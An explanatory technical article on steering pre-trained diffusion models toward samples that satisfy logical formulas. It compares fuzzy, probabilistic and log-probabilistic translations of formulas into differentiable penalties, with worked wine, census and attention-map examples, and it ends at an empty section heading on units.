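# Steering pre-trained generative models with soft logical constraints

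## Pre-trained generators, logical formulas and the distribution to aim for

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new ones that resemble them. A model trained on a table of wine measurements, for instance, outputs new rows of plausible measurements. Users often want only some of the outputs, such as wines with at least 11% alcohol, or pairs of handwritten digits that add up to ten. A logical formula can state such a condition exactly. Steering with soft logical constraints leaves the generator unchanged. It turns the formula into a smooth function that rates how well a sample meets the condition, and uses the slope of that function to push samples toward the condition as they form.

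Most of the method comes from work on diffusion models, a family of generators whose uses include images, video, medical imaging and genomics (*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, 2025). Scassola, Saccani and colleagues worked out a version for logical formulas in *Zero-Shot Conditioning of Score-Based Diffusion Models by Neuro-Symbolic Constraints* (2023). One of their experiments, on white wine data, is small enough to follow by hand.

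### What a diffusion model learns

Training begins by spoiling the data. Take a real sample x₀ and add Gaussian noise to it:

xₜ = x₀ + √t · z

Here z is a vector of standard normal random numbers and t is the noise level. At t = 0 the sample is intact. At a large t almost nothing of it remains visible, and the noisy samples follow something close to a plain Gaussian, which is easy to draw from. (Some schedules also shrink x₀ as the noise grows, which changes the constants and little else.) Write p(x) for the density of clean samples and pₜ(x) for the density of noisy ones at level t. The model learns the score,

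s(x, t) = ∇ log pₜ(x),

which is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the sample. One can picture it as an arrow at every point, aimed at the region where samples lie more densely. The arrows carry all the information in the density except an overall constant, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

Nobody knows the score in advance, but a neural network can learn it by denoising. The network receives xₜ and t and tries to predict −z/√t, which is the added noise with its sign reversed and its scale changed. Many clean samples could have produced the same xₜ, so no prediction is right every time. Under squared error the best prediction is the average, and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that this average equals the score. The same identity yields the clean estimate, the average of all the finished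 samples that could lie behind a noisy one:

E[x₀ | xₜ = x] = x + t · s(x, t)

Suppose the alcohol content of the model's wines is normally distributed with mean 10.5 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 3. Noisy readings then have variance 4. At a reading of 12.5, the score is −(12.5 − 10.5)/4 = −0.5, and the clean estimate is 12.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = 11.0.

Generation runs the noising backwards. The sampler draws a starting point from the broad Gaussian and then repeats a small step many times, lowering t by h at each one:

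x ← x + h · s(x, t) + √h · z

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built their samplers on an older theorem about reversing diffusion processes. According to that theorem, the reverse process depends on the data only through the score at each noise level. With exact scores and very small steps, the samples follow p(x). In practice, the network's scores are approximate and the steps are larger, which adds some error.

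Sampling is a different task from optimisation. Lu gives the example of a distribution with half its probability near each of two separate peaks. An optimiser can correctly return just one peak, but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

### The vocabulary of formulas

The wine model of Scassola and colleagues covers eleven measurements per wine. They asked it for wines that satisfy

(fixed acidity between 5 and 6, OR fixed acidity between 8 and 9) AND alcohol ≥ 11 AND (residual sugar ≤ 5 → citric acid ≥ 0.5)

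The smallest statements in a formula are its atoms. "Alcohol ≥ 11" is one atom. "Fixed acidity between 5 and 6" combines two, "at least 5" and "at most 6". Counted this way, the whole formula has seven atoms. AND is true when both of its parts are true, OR is true when at least one is, and NOT swaps true and false.

The arrow is implication, "if a, then b", which logic treats as "not a, or b". It is false only when a is true and b is false. A wine with residual sugar of 7 satisfies the last clause whatever its citric acid, because the "if" part is false for that wine. A wine with residual sugar of 2 and citric acid of 0.3 violates the clause.

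Before turning a formula into a penalty, it helps to rewrite it in negation normal form, where NOT applies only to atoms. Once the implications are gone, three rules are enough: NOT (a AND b) becomes (NOT a) OR (NOT b), NOT (a OR b) becomes (NOT a) AND (NOT b), and two consecutive NOTs cancel. For example, "not (acidity at least 5 and at most 6)" becomes "acidity below 5, or acidity above 6". In the wine formula, the implication becomes "residual sugar > 5 OR citric acid ≥ 0.5", and NOT disappears because the opposite of an inequality is another inequality. Scassola and colleagues use this form for numerical stability, since it avoids computing a soft version of NOT for a compound formula.

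"For all" and "exists" abbreviate chains of AND and OR, respectively. In an epidemic simulation with 30 time steps, "for all t, the number of infected people is at most 20" stands for 30 atoms joined by AND. For a pair of digit images, "there exists an i from 1 to 9 such that the first image shows i and the second shows 10 − i" stands for nine alternatives joined by OR, and an image classifier evaluates each atom. The abbreviation works only over a finite list that is known beforehand.

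### The hard target and the soft target

Let π(x) equal 1 when a sample meets the formula and 0 when it does not. The exact distribution to aim for is then

p(x | π) = p(x) π(x) / Z

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and it equals the chance that an unconstrained sample satisfies the formula. Samples that fail get probability zero. The rest keep their relative odds, so if the model produces one permitted wine twice as often as another, the target distribution does too.

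A gradient-based sampler cannot use π directly. The function is flat everywhere except for a jump at the boundary, so its gradient is zero or undefined and gives no direction in which to move. Hence the soft constraint, a differentiable function c(x), and the soft target

pᶜ(x) = p(x) e^c(x) / Z

with a Z of its own. If c never rises above zero, e^c(x) acts as a weight between 0 and 1. A sample with c = 0 keeps its full weight, and one with c = −2.3 keeps about a tenth of it. A function c that stays near zero where the formula holds, and drops steeply where it fails, brings the soft target close to the hard one.

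The soft target pᶜ is also the best compromise between satisfying the constraint and staying close to the original model p. Lu proves that, among all distributions q, it maximises the average of c under q minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Any distribution with a higher average of c must therefore be farther from p. Work on steering generators toward a numerical reward, such as a rating of image quality, uses the same formula with the reward in place of c. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) presents it as a standard formalisation, and *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) presents it as the typical framework for guiding flow-based models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. A logical penalty is one kind of reward, so methods from that literature apply here too.

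Computing Z would mean integrating over every possible sample, which is hopeless for images and unpleasant even for eleven wine measurements. The score makes the computation unnecessary:

∇ log pᶜ(x) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇c(x) − ∇ log Z = s(x, 0) + ∇c(x)

Z does not depend on x, so the gradient of its logarithm is zero. At zero noise, the constrained score is therefore the learned score plus the gradient of c.

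In the alcohol example, a crude penalty is c(x) = −(11 − x)² below 11 and zero above it. At x = 10 the learned score is +0.5 and the penalty's gradient adds +2, so both push x upward. The two terms cancel at about 10.83, where the soft target peaks. The most likely value under this target therefore violates the condition, and only a steeper penalty would bring the peak closer to 11.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

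The sum s + ∇c is exact only at zero noise, whereas a diffusion sampler spends nearly all its steps at higher noise levels. Bayes' rule gives the right correction there. Let y be a condition, for example a class label. For noisy samples at level t,

pₜ(x | y) = pₜ(x) pₜ(y | x) / p(y)

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes p(y), just as it removed Z:

∇ log pₜ(x | y) = s(x, t) + ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

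Adding such a term to the score is called guidance. Song and colleagues used it to generate images of a chosen class from a model trained without labels. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used it to trade diversity for fidelity.

The difficult term is pₜ(y | x), the probability that the finished sample will have property y, given the current noisy sample. In the alcohol example, the noisy reading of 12.5 had a clean estimate of 11.0, and the possible finished values spread evenly around that estimate, so the chance of ending at 11 or above is one half. Applying the test "alcohol ≥ 11" to the noisy reading would instead give an unqualified yes. An image classifier trained only on clean photographs makes a similar error on noisy images, which are also unlike anything in its training set.

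The usual remedy is to add noise at random levels to labelled examples and train a classifier to predict the label from the noisy version and the level t. Lai and colleagues note among the method's limitations that covering all noise levels is resource-intensive and that inputs that are nearly pure noise are hard to classify. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that a ready-made classifier generally cannot be used. Its alternative needs no classifier, but the condition has to be present during training because the diffusion model is trained both with and without it and the two resulting scores are mixed.

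Either way, training has to be repeated for each condition. Someone who raises the alcohol threshold from 11 to 11.5 has to train again, unless the first model already took the threshold as an input. Rare conditions also provide few positive examples. If 1.67% of wines meet a formula, a table of 5,000 rows holds only about 80 of them. Scassola and colleagues add that a conditional model learns its rule from labelled data even when the user could write the rule as a function, and that such models often lack robustness as a result. Training makes sense for a fixed condition that thousands of users will request, but it is a poor fit for an analyst who tries a new formula every few minutes.

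### Rejection sampling and its price

Rejection sampling can sample exactly from the soft target without any training or gradients. It draws a sample x from the unconstrained model, keeps it with probability e^c(x), and otherwise discards it and draws again. This requires c(x) ≤ 0, so that e^c(x) is a valid probability. The kept samples have density proportional to p(x)e^c(x), which is the target. With a hard constraint, the procedure keeps every sample that satisfies the formula and discards the rest.

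The share of draws that survive equals Z, so each kept sample takes 1/Z draws on average. For the wine formula, Scassola and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of about 1.67%, or roughly 60 draws per kept sample. The 5,000 samples they compared against their own method therefore required about 300,000 draws. That is feasible for a small network that outputs eleven numbers, but much less so for a large image model. The number of draws also rises quickly as formulas grow. If two independent conditions are each met by 1.67% of samples, only about 0.03% meet both, so each kept sample takes about 3,600 draws. Lai and colleagues call the approach rarely practical for rare or high-dimensional conditions.

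Rejection sampling is mainly useful as a reference. Where it is feasible, it shows what a correct answer looks like, at least relative to the model. If the unconstrained generator has the wrong proportion of sweet wines, rejection sampling reproduces that mistake.

### Satisfying the formula and matching the distribution

A user of a steered generator may want only samples that satisfy the formula, or may also want them to be distributed like the model's own samples that satisfy it. The second goal is harder to achieve, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

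Suppose that 8% of the wines a model generates satisfy the whole wine formula with acidity in the lower band, and 2% satisfy it with acidity in the upper band. The correct conditional distribution then puts 80% of its samples in the lower band and 20% in the upper. A sampler that always lands in the lower band satisfies the formula every time, but its output would give a wrong estimate of average acidity. Scassola and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked for pairs of digits summing to ten. According to the classifier, about 96% of the pairs were correct, but every pair combined either 2 with 8 or 4 with 6, so others such as 3 and 7 never appeared.

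Samples from exactly the right soft distribution can also violate the hard formula, because that distribution gives some probability to near misses. In the wine experiment, rejection sampling drew from the soft distribution exactly, and only about 92% of its samples met the hard formula.

A skewed distribution is acceptable to a designer who wants one good picture with a given property, but it is a problem for synthetic tables and simulated epidemics, which people usually generate for their frequencies. Scassola and colleagues observe that earlier methods for steering without retraining aimed for good-looking, valid samples and did not check whether those samples followed the correct conditional distribution.

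## Translating a formula into a differentiable penalty

The soft target weights each sample by e^c(x), so c determines which samples the sampler favours and where it pushes the rest. The quadratic penalty for alcohol below 11 handled a single inequality, but a formula with seven atoms, an OR and an implication needs a systematic translation, with one rule to score each atom and others to combine the scores. The resulting c must approximate the hard formula and also have a useful slope far from the permitted region, because most samples start there when only one wine in sixty satisfies the formula.

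### What the atoms measure

The margin of an inequality a(x) ≥ b(x) is the difference a(x) − b(x), which is positive when a exceeds b and negative when the inequality fails. For "alcohol ≥ 11", a wine at 10.9 has a margin of −0.1. Scassola and colleagues allow any differentiable functions for a and b, so an atom can do more than compare one column with one number. One of their constraints applied to wines generated in pairs and required the first to have over one percentage point more alcohol than the second. About 27% of unconstrained pairs satisfied it, compared with 99% of steered pairs. Another experiment required the upper half of a digit image to be brighter on average than the lower half by a set amount.

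Categories must be encoded as numbers before a constraint on them can have a gradient. One-hot encoding gives each category its own coordinate, equal to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. The model generates these coordinates as real numbers, and the largest one determines the category at the end. Scassola and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census table, which has five numerical and ten categorical columns. They asked for people aged 40 or over who either had a master's degree or were not in the category "White". "Education = Masters" became "the Masters coordinate equals 1", and "race ≠ White" became "the White coordinate equals 0". Every generated row satisfied the formula, while rejection sampling accepted only 1.73% of its draws. The condition on the White coordinate does not constrain the other race coordinates, so only the learned score keeps exactly one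 of them near 1.

A condition like "this image shows a 7" can't be written as a short expression in pixel values, so a trained classifier has to supply that atom. In the digit-sum experiment, the atom was the equation "the classifier's probability for digit i equals 1". The logarithm of that probability can also serve as the penalty, since it is 0 for certainty and negative otherwise. Either way, the classifier's mistakes carry over to the atom. On visual inspection, about 12% of the digits in that experiment were not valid digits, although the classifier had given nearly every pair labels that added up to ten.

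The generator's internal state can also supply atoms. Many text-to-image models compute an attention map for each word of the prompt, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the word influences each part of the picture. *Predicated Diffusion*, by Sueyoshi and Matsubara, treats each number as a degree of truth, and its method depends on how these degrees combine.

### Degrees of truth and their gradients

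Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Its versions of AND are the t-norms. A t-norm T(a, b) gives the same result whatever the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and returns a when the other input is 1. If NOT a is 1 − a, each t-norm also determines a matching OR, namely 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). Three pairs are in common use:

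- Gödel: AND is min(a, b), OR is max(a, b).
- Łukasiewicz: AND is max(a + b − 1, 0), OR is min(a + b, 1).
- Product: AND is a·b, OR is a + b − a·b.

The Łukasiewicz, product and Gödel definitions of "and" all agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Between those values, they correspond to different assumptions about how the statements are related. If a and b are the probabilities of two events, the probability that both happen can lie anywhere from the Łukasiewicz value to the Gödel value, and it equals the product when the events are independent. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the range is 0.3 to 0.6 and the product is 0.42.

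The fuzzy operators differ more in their gradients. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) derived these gradients for neural networks that train on logical rules, and the derivatives are the same in steering. The minimum has derivative 1 for its smaller input and 0 for the other, a property they call single-passing. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) proves that any composition of single-passing functions is also single-passing. A formula built only from Gödel operators therefore passes a gradient to at most one atom at a time, however long it is.

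This can leave the search stuck. For example, suppose the formula is (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c), with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first clause has the lower truth value, so the gradient raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second clause has the lower value and the gradient reverses. Then a hovers around 0.5, while b and c never move, even though raising either could help. Van Krieken and colleagues found that gradient ascent solved this formula from only 88.8% of random starting points.

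The Łukasiewicz AND is worse for this purpose because it is flat at zero whenever a + b < 1, which covers half of all possible input pairs. With n inputs, the gradient is non-zero on only 1/n! of the input space, or 1/5,040 for seven inputs, so a sample that fails several conditions gets no gradient toward satisfying them.

The derivative of the product a·b with respect to a is b. When a and b are both close to 0, so are the derivatives, although that is when the sample most needs correcting. Taking the logarithm removes this problem. The log of the product is ln a + ln b, whose derivative with respect to a is 1/a, so the atom with the lowest truth value gets the largest gradient. Van Krieken and colleagues judged this version particularly promising. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) also describes the product's gradients as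 vanishing when any input nears 0, and log versions as a partial remedy.

Van Krieken and colleagues had particular trouble with implication. Some fuzzy logics define "if a, then c" as fully true whenever a ≤ c, so its gradient is zero on half of its inputs. The Gödel version can only raise c. The ordinary reading, "NOT a OR c", can be repaired by raising c or lowering a. In training, one of these changes is usually wrong. If a network labels an object as a non-black raven, the error is more probably in the bird label than in the colour, since most non-black things are not ravens. In steering, either change leads to a permitted sample. A wine that breaks "residual sugar ≤ 5 → citric acid ≥ 0.5" can gain sugar or citric acid, and the learned score helps determine which result is plausible.

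### An application to attention maps

Sueyoshi and Matsubara presented Predicated Diffusion at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. They wanted to correct a common failure of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that often left out one of two objects in a prompt or gave an object the wrong colour. They translated each prompt into formulas about its attention maps, using the product operators, and took the negative logarithm as a loss. Write A_dog[i] for the value of the "dog" map at position i. "There is a dog" is an OR over all positions, which gives the loss

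−ln(1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − A_dog[i]))

"The dog is black" becomes "every position that shows a dog shows something black":

−∑ᵢ ln(1 − A_dog[i] · (1 − A_black[i]))

Where the dog value is 0.9 and the black value is 0.2, the term is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. Where the dog value is 0.1 and the black value is still 0.2, the term is about 0.08. The loss therefore affects the dog much more than the background.

For "a black dog and a white cat", the loss also included the converse statements, such as "every black position shows the dog". Statements that the dog is not white and the cat is not black were added at a reduced weight of 0.3. "A man holding a bag" became "every position that shows the bag also shows the man", which pulls the two together. The gradient of the total loss guided the first 25 of the 50 sampling steps.

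Human evaluators judged the images. For 400 prompts that named two objects, plain Stable Diffusion left out an object in 54.7% of cases and Predicated Diffusion in 18.5%. When each object also had an adjective, the share of images with an attribute on the wrong object fell from 88.5% to 33.0%, and the share that matched the prompt rose from 6.0% to 44.8%. In a smaller test with ten prompts and twenty images each, the subject failed to hold or wear the object in 29.5% of images, down from 52.5%.

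Sueyoshi and Matsubara show that an earlier method, Attend-and-Excite, uses exactly the loss that Gödel logic gives for "there is a dog and there is a cat". On the two-object prompts, their own method enforced the same formula on the same kind of map, but used log-products where Attend-and-Excite used minimum and maximum. Comparing the two therefore isolates the choice of connectives fairly well. Objects were missing in 25.3% of cases with the Gödel version and 18.5% with the product version, but the shares of images that matched the prompt hardly differed, at 29.5% and 30.3%. Much of the larger gain on the colour prompts probably came from the extra formulas about colour, which Attend-and-Excite lacks.

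Attention maps are indirect atoms. A high value shows that a word influences a region, but the finished picture may still lack the object. The one-to-one formulas also fail for "a black dog and a white dog", because they contradict each other when both adjectives modify the same noun.

### Losses and exact counts

Some translations do not use a scale from 0 to 1. DL2, a logic designed for training neural networks, assigns each formula a loss, with zero meaning true. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) sets out DL2 in its original orientation, where the atom a ≤ b has loss max(a − b, 0), AND adds the losses and OR multiplies them. When the inequality is violated, the atom's loss has a slope of 1 with respect to a − b, however large the violation.

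DL2 multiplies the penalties of two alternatives to get the penalty for their OR, which is awkward for steering because the result depends on the choice of units. Penalties of 2 and 3 give an OR penalty of 6, which is larger than either. In units ten times larger, the same violations have penalties of 0.2 and 0.3, and the OR penalty is 0.06, which is smaller than either. DL2 also has no NOT for compound formulas. Its penalty for "a ≠ b" is a fixed constant when the two are equal, so it provides no gradient to push them apart.

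Semantic loss keeps the probabilities but replaces the step-by-step combination with an exact count. Suppose atom i is true with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. List every way of assigning true or false to the atoms, keep the assignments that satisfy the formula, and add up their probabilities:

P = ∑ (over satisfying assignments) ∏ᵢ (pᵢ if atom i is true, 1 − pᵢ if it is false)

The loss is −ln P, where P is the total probability of the assignments that satisfy the formula. Logically equivalent formulas have the same satisfying assignments, so they have the same loss. For example, if A has probability p, then P for "A AND A" is also p, whereas the product t-norm gives p².

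Semantic loss can be slow to compute because the number of assignments doubles with each added atom. Seven atoms have 128 assignments, and thirty have more than a billion. Compiling the formula into a circuit that reuses shared sums can shorten the computation greatly, but some formulas have no small circuit. In *logLTN*, Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) mention this exponential counting problem as a reason why fuzzy methods are simpler to use. Even so, semantic loss has been used to train generators of structured objects such as molecular graphs, in earlier work that Upreti and Belle (2026) describe in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*.

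### Logic Tensor Networks and the move to logarithms

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) are a framework for training neural networks to satisfy logical formulas. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) lists exploding gradients alongside single-passing and vanishing ones. The framework's preferred operators keep the product t-norm but shift truth values slightly away from 0 and 1, where gradients become problematic. As a result, a AND true no longer equals a. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) treats this as a general tension, since such frameworks obtain well-behaved gradients by changing the logic.

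Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, extended the framework to rules about time steps, positions in a sequence and nodes in a graph. Upreti and Belle used the framework to train a generator, so that the rule becomes part of the generator's parameters. They added a logical loss to the usual objective and, in one experiment, raised the weight of that loss from 0.05 to 0.30 over the first 80 rounds of training.

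Badreddine and colleagues moved the whole LTN computation into logarithms. AND becomes a sum of log-truth values. For OR they began with the maximum, which passes a gradient to one alternative only, and looked for a smooth replacement. The usual candidate, LogSumExp, lies slightly above the true maximum, so a log-truth value can rise above 0. In their experiments it reached 5, equivalent to a "degree of truth" of about 150. They therefore chose LogMeanExp, which averages over the n alternatives:

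LME(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/α) · ln( (1/n) ∑ᵢ e^(αxᵢ) )

Its value always lies between max − ln(n)/α and max, where α sets how closely it follows the maximum.

Smoothing made a large difference in training. When grouping 801 gene-expression samples into five clusters, the adjusted Rand index (1 means perfect agreement with the true groups) was 0.71 with LogMeanExp and 0.35 with the plain maximum. When a network learned to read digits from the sums of two-digit numbers, using 1,500 training examples, its accuracy was 88.3% with LogMeanExp and 48.4% with the plain maximum.

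They also replaced the sum that represented "for all" with an average. Under a sum, a rule that ranged over 801 samples overwhelmed one over five clusters, and the clustering score fell to 0.36.

### Log-probabilistic logic

Scassola and colleagues designed their translation for sampling. They call it log-probabilistic logic, and it consists of the product operators in logarithmic form together with a matching rule for inequalities:

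| Formula | Penalty c |
|---|---|
| a ≥ b | −ln(1 + e^(−k(a − b))) |
| a ≤ b | −ln(1 + e^(−k(b − a))) |
| a = b | the penalty for a ≥ b plus the penalty for a ≤ b |
| φ₁ AND φ₂ | c₁ + c₂ |
| φ₁ OR φ₂ | ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ − e^(c₁ + c₂)) |
| NOT φ | ln(1 − e^c) |

The hardness k sets how steeply the penalty grows with the violation. The next section covers how k affects the samples. Every penalty is at most zero, as rejection sampling requires.

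The weight of a single inequality, e^c = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − b))), is the probability that the inequality holds after a random error is added to the margin a − b. The error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) with scale 1/k. AND and OR combine these probabilities as if each inequality had its own independent error.

Take k = 30 and two atoms with margins of +0.1 and −0.1:

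- The satisfied atom has penalty −ln(1 + e^(−3)) ≈ −0.049, a weight of 0.953.
- The violated atom has penalty −ln(1 + e^3) ≈ −3.049, a weight of 0.047.
- Their AND is the sum, about −3.097, a weight of 0.045.
- Their OR is ln(0.953 + 0.047 − 0.045) ≈ −0.046, a weight of 0.955.

The AND is slightly worse than its worse part, and the OR is slightly better than its better part. The slope of an atom with respect to its margin is k(1 − e^c), which is 28.6 for the violated atom and 1.4 for the satisfied one. A satisfied inequality therefore still pushes the sample a little further inside.

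The same two atoms also form an equality that misses by 0.1, so its penalty is −3.097. Even an exact match has a penalty of −2 ln 2 ≈ −1.386, a weight of one quarter, because both halves sit on their boundary. When AND joins the equality to the rest of a formula, this constant is absorbed into Z. Inside an OR it remains, and a perfectly satisfied equality counts as only one-quarter true. For restoring blurred or downsampled photographs, Scassola and colleagues replaced this form with a squared difference, whose slope grows without limit as the error grows, while the slope of the logical version never exceeds k.

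The whole wine formula can now be written out. Let ℓ(m) stand for −ln(1 + e^(−km)) and or(u, v) for the OR rule:

c(x) = or( ℓ(acidity − 5) + ℓ(6 − acidity), ℓ(acidity − 8) + ℓ(9 − acidity) ) + ℓ(alcohol − 11) + or( ℓ(sugar − 5), ℓ(citric acid − 0.5) )

A wine with acidity 5.5, alcohol 10.9, sugar 7 and citric acid 0.3 lies inside the lower acidity band and has enough sugar to satisfy the last clause. Only the alcohol term contributes noticeably to the total, which is about −3.05.

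Suppose instead that the acidity is 6.9. The lower band is 0.9 away and the upper band 1.1 away, so at k = 30 the two alternatives have penalties of about −27 and −33. The gradient of the OR splits between them in proportion to e^(−27) and e^(−33), so the lower band gets 99.75% of it and the upper band 0.25%. Far from every alternative, the probabilistic OR therefore behaves almost like the maximum, which passes the gradient to only one alternative. LogMeanExp with α = 1 splits the gradient in the same proportions in this region, and a smaller α spreads it more evenly.

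The two versions of OR differ near the permitted region. Suppose exactly one of nine alternatives holds and the rest are far from true. The probabilistic OR gives about 0, while LogMeanExp with α = 1 gives ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2. If every permitted sample satisfies exactly one alternative, this offset is the same for all of them and Z absorbs it. If the alternatives overlap, LogMeanExp gives a sample that satisfies two of them twice the weight of a sample that satisfies one, which distorts the target.

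The averaged "for all" of logLTN is also unsuitable for steering when a rule has to hold everywhere, because an average that balances several training losses also dilutes a single violation in a long list. For example, if thirty atoms joined by AND at k = 30 all have a margin of +0.1 and one slips to −0.1, the sample's weight falls to about 5% of its former value under the sum, but only to about 90% under the average.

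### Comparing the translations

The table uses 1 − a for NOT in the three fuzzy logics. "Idempotent" means that A AND A has the same value as A, and "De Morgan" refers to the rules that move NOT inside AND and OR.

| Translation | Where gradients vanish | Which laws survive | Probabilistic meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (min, max) | For every atom except the one that sets the value | Idempotent, associative, distributive, De Morgan; "A or not A" can fall to 0.5 | Upper limit for AND, lower limit for OR |
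| Łukasiewicz | On half of all input pairs; on all but 1/n! of inputs for n atoms | Associative, De Morgan, "A or not A"; not idempotent or distributive | Lower limit for AND, upper limit for OR |
| Product, without logarithms | For AND, when the other inputs are near 0; for OR, when another is near 1 | Associative, De Morgan; not idempotent or distributive | Exact for independent parts |
| DL2 | At satisfied inequalities and for "≠" | Associative AND; not idempotent; no general NOT | None |
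| Semantic loss | Where changing the atom would not change the formula's probability | All classical equivalences | Exact for independent atoms |
| logLTN | Nearly, for the weaker alternatives of an OR | Associative AND; De Morgan only as inequalities | For AND of independent parts; none for its OR or averaged "for all" |
| Log-probabilistic logic | Nearly, for the weaker alternatives of an OR | Associative, De Morgan; not idempotent or distributive | Exact for independent parts |

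Experiments that compare these logics mostly concern training, and no single logic performs best in all of them. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, a 2026 comparison, examined shadow-lifting, the property that when all the parts of an AND are equally true, improving any one of them raises the value of the whole. In its experiments, logics built around this property consistently beat fuzzy ones. Among the fuzzy t-norms it examined, only the product has the property.

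*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found that fuzzy logics did better than DL2 on a constraint with an implication, while DL2 did slightly better on a constraint on groups. It also found that a badly chosen weight on the logical loss could make an operator that should perform poorly outperform others. Rankings from training are therefore a weak guide to steering, where the value of c also matters because e^c multiplies the density of the target.

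The log-probabilistic version has two practical advantages for steering. Its slope stays close to k for a badly violated atom in an AND, and the penalty has a probabilistic meaning that also covers OR. Semantic loss has better logical properties and is worth computing when a formula has few atoms or compiles into a small circuit.

### Repeated clauses and independence

The product reading counts a repeated clause twice. Suppose an analyst assembles a formula from two templates that both contain "alcohol ≥ 11". The repetition does not change the hard formula, but for a wine at 10.9 and k = 30, it changes the penalty from −3.049 to −6.097 and reduces the weight from 0.047 to about 0.002. In terms of random errors, the repeated atom has to pass two independent tests. For clear violations, this has the same effect as doubling k for that atom alone.

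Clauses that merely overlap have the same problem. "Alcohol ≥ 11" implies "alcohol ≥ 10.9", so adding the second clause changes nothing logically. But a wine at 10.5 has penalties of about −15 and −12 for the two clauses, and their AND gives −27. Semantic loss corrects for an exact repeat because both copies are the same atom, but it treats these two thresholds as independent atoms unless someone adds the rule that connects them.

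Other rewritings change the penalty too. When A, B and C each have truth value 0.5, "A AND (B OR C)" comes to 0.375 and the equivalent "(A AND B) OR (A AND C)" comes to 0.4375. "A OR NOT A", which is always true in classical logic, comes to 0.75. The discrepancies shrink as the atoms approach 0 or 1, so they matter most near the boundary between true and false.

No choice of AND removes the problem without a cost elsewhere. Affeldt and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no AND can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. A short argument shows why, for any AND that never falls when an input rises. Call the function f and suppose it has all three properties. Take b slightly below a. By idempotence f(a, a) = a, and by shadow-lifting the value drops when one input drops, so g = f(a, b) is less than a. Associativity then gives

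f(a, g) = f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b) = g

Idempotence also gives f(g, g) = g. Raising the first input from g to a therefore leaves the value unchanged, so f is flat over that range. This contradicts shadow-lifting, which requires a positive slope at (g, g).

The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. The product has it but is not idempotent, and the same is true of the log-probabilistic logic, so repeating a condition makes it stricter. Simplifying the formula before translating it, by removing duplicates and clauses that others already imply, prevents this from happening by accident. When a condition should be stricter, a separate k for that atom has the same effect as repetition and is more explicit.

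### Numerical stability and negation

Taking logarithms would help even if arithmetic were exact. At a margin of −1 and k = 30, the truth value of an atom is about 9 × 10^(−14). Its slope is about 3 × 10^(−12), which is far too small to move a sample, while the slope of its logarithm is about 30.

Computer arithmetic adds further problems. Many models run in 32-bit precision, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10^(−45) or above about 3.4 × 10^38. A wine with a sugar content of 2 misses "sugar ≥ 5" by 3, so at k = 30 the atom's formula contains e^90 ≈ 1.2 × 10^39. That overflows, and the penalty becomes minus infinity. An equivalent expression avoids large exponentials. With m for the margin, it is

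ℓ(m) = min(km, 0) − ln(1 + e^(−|km|))

This gives −90, as it should. Standard machine-learning libraries supply the same function under the name log-sigmoid.

The OR rule needs similar care. When two alternatives each have a penalty of −200, their exponentials are about 10^(−87), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The plain formula then takes the logarithm of zero and returns minus infinity, and the gradient is no longer a number. Scassola and colleagues factor out the larger penalty. With M for the larger of the two and m now for the smaller,

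or(M, m) = M + ln(1 + e^(m − M) − e^m)

For two penalties of −200, this is −200 + ln 2 ≈ −199.3. The gradient is finite, and each alternative gets half of it.

NOT is the hardest operation to keep stable. For example, a satisfied inequality with a margin of +1 at k = 30 has a penalty c of about −9 × 10^(−14), and its negation should have a penalty of −30. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, e^c rounds to exactly 1, which loses the information about the margin and turns ln(1 − e^c) into the logarithm of zero.

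Negation normal form solves this by applying negation only to atoms, where the margin is still available. For an inequality, reversing the margin gives the penalty of the negation. For a classifier, the negation of "class i" is the logarithm of the combined probability of all other classes. Badreddine and colleagues derived a stable expression for computing it from the network's raw outputs.

The rewriting doesn't change the penalty in log-probabilistic logic, because the product operators satisfy De Morgan's rule: 1 − ab = (1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a)(1 − b). In logLTN, which combines the product with a maximum, De Morgan's rules hold only as inequalities, so the rewritten formula can have a lower truth value than the original. Scassola and colleagues chose the probabilistic OR over LogMeanExp partly to keep the rewriting exact.

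Keeping NOT consistent also limits the choice of atom. A simpler penalty, k times the margin when the inequality fails and zero otherwise, would stop pushing samples that already comply. Scassola and colleagues mention this option but note that it does not fit the rule for NOT. With a margin of +0.1, the penalty is 0, so the NOT rule gives minus infinity, while applying the penalty directly to the reversed inequality gives −3. The simpler penalty can still work for formulas in negation normal form, which never use the NOT rule, but it no longer has an exact probabilistic meaning.

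### Units and normalised data

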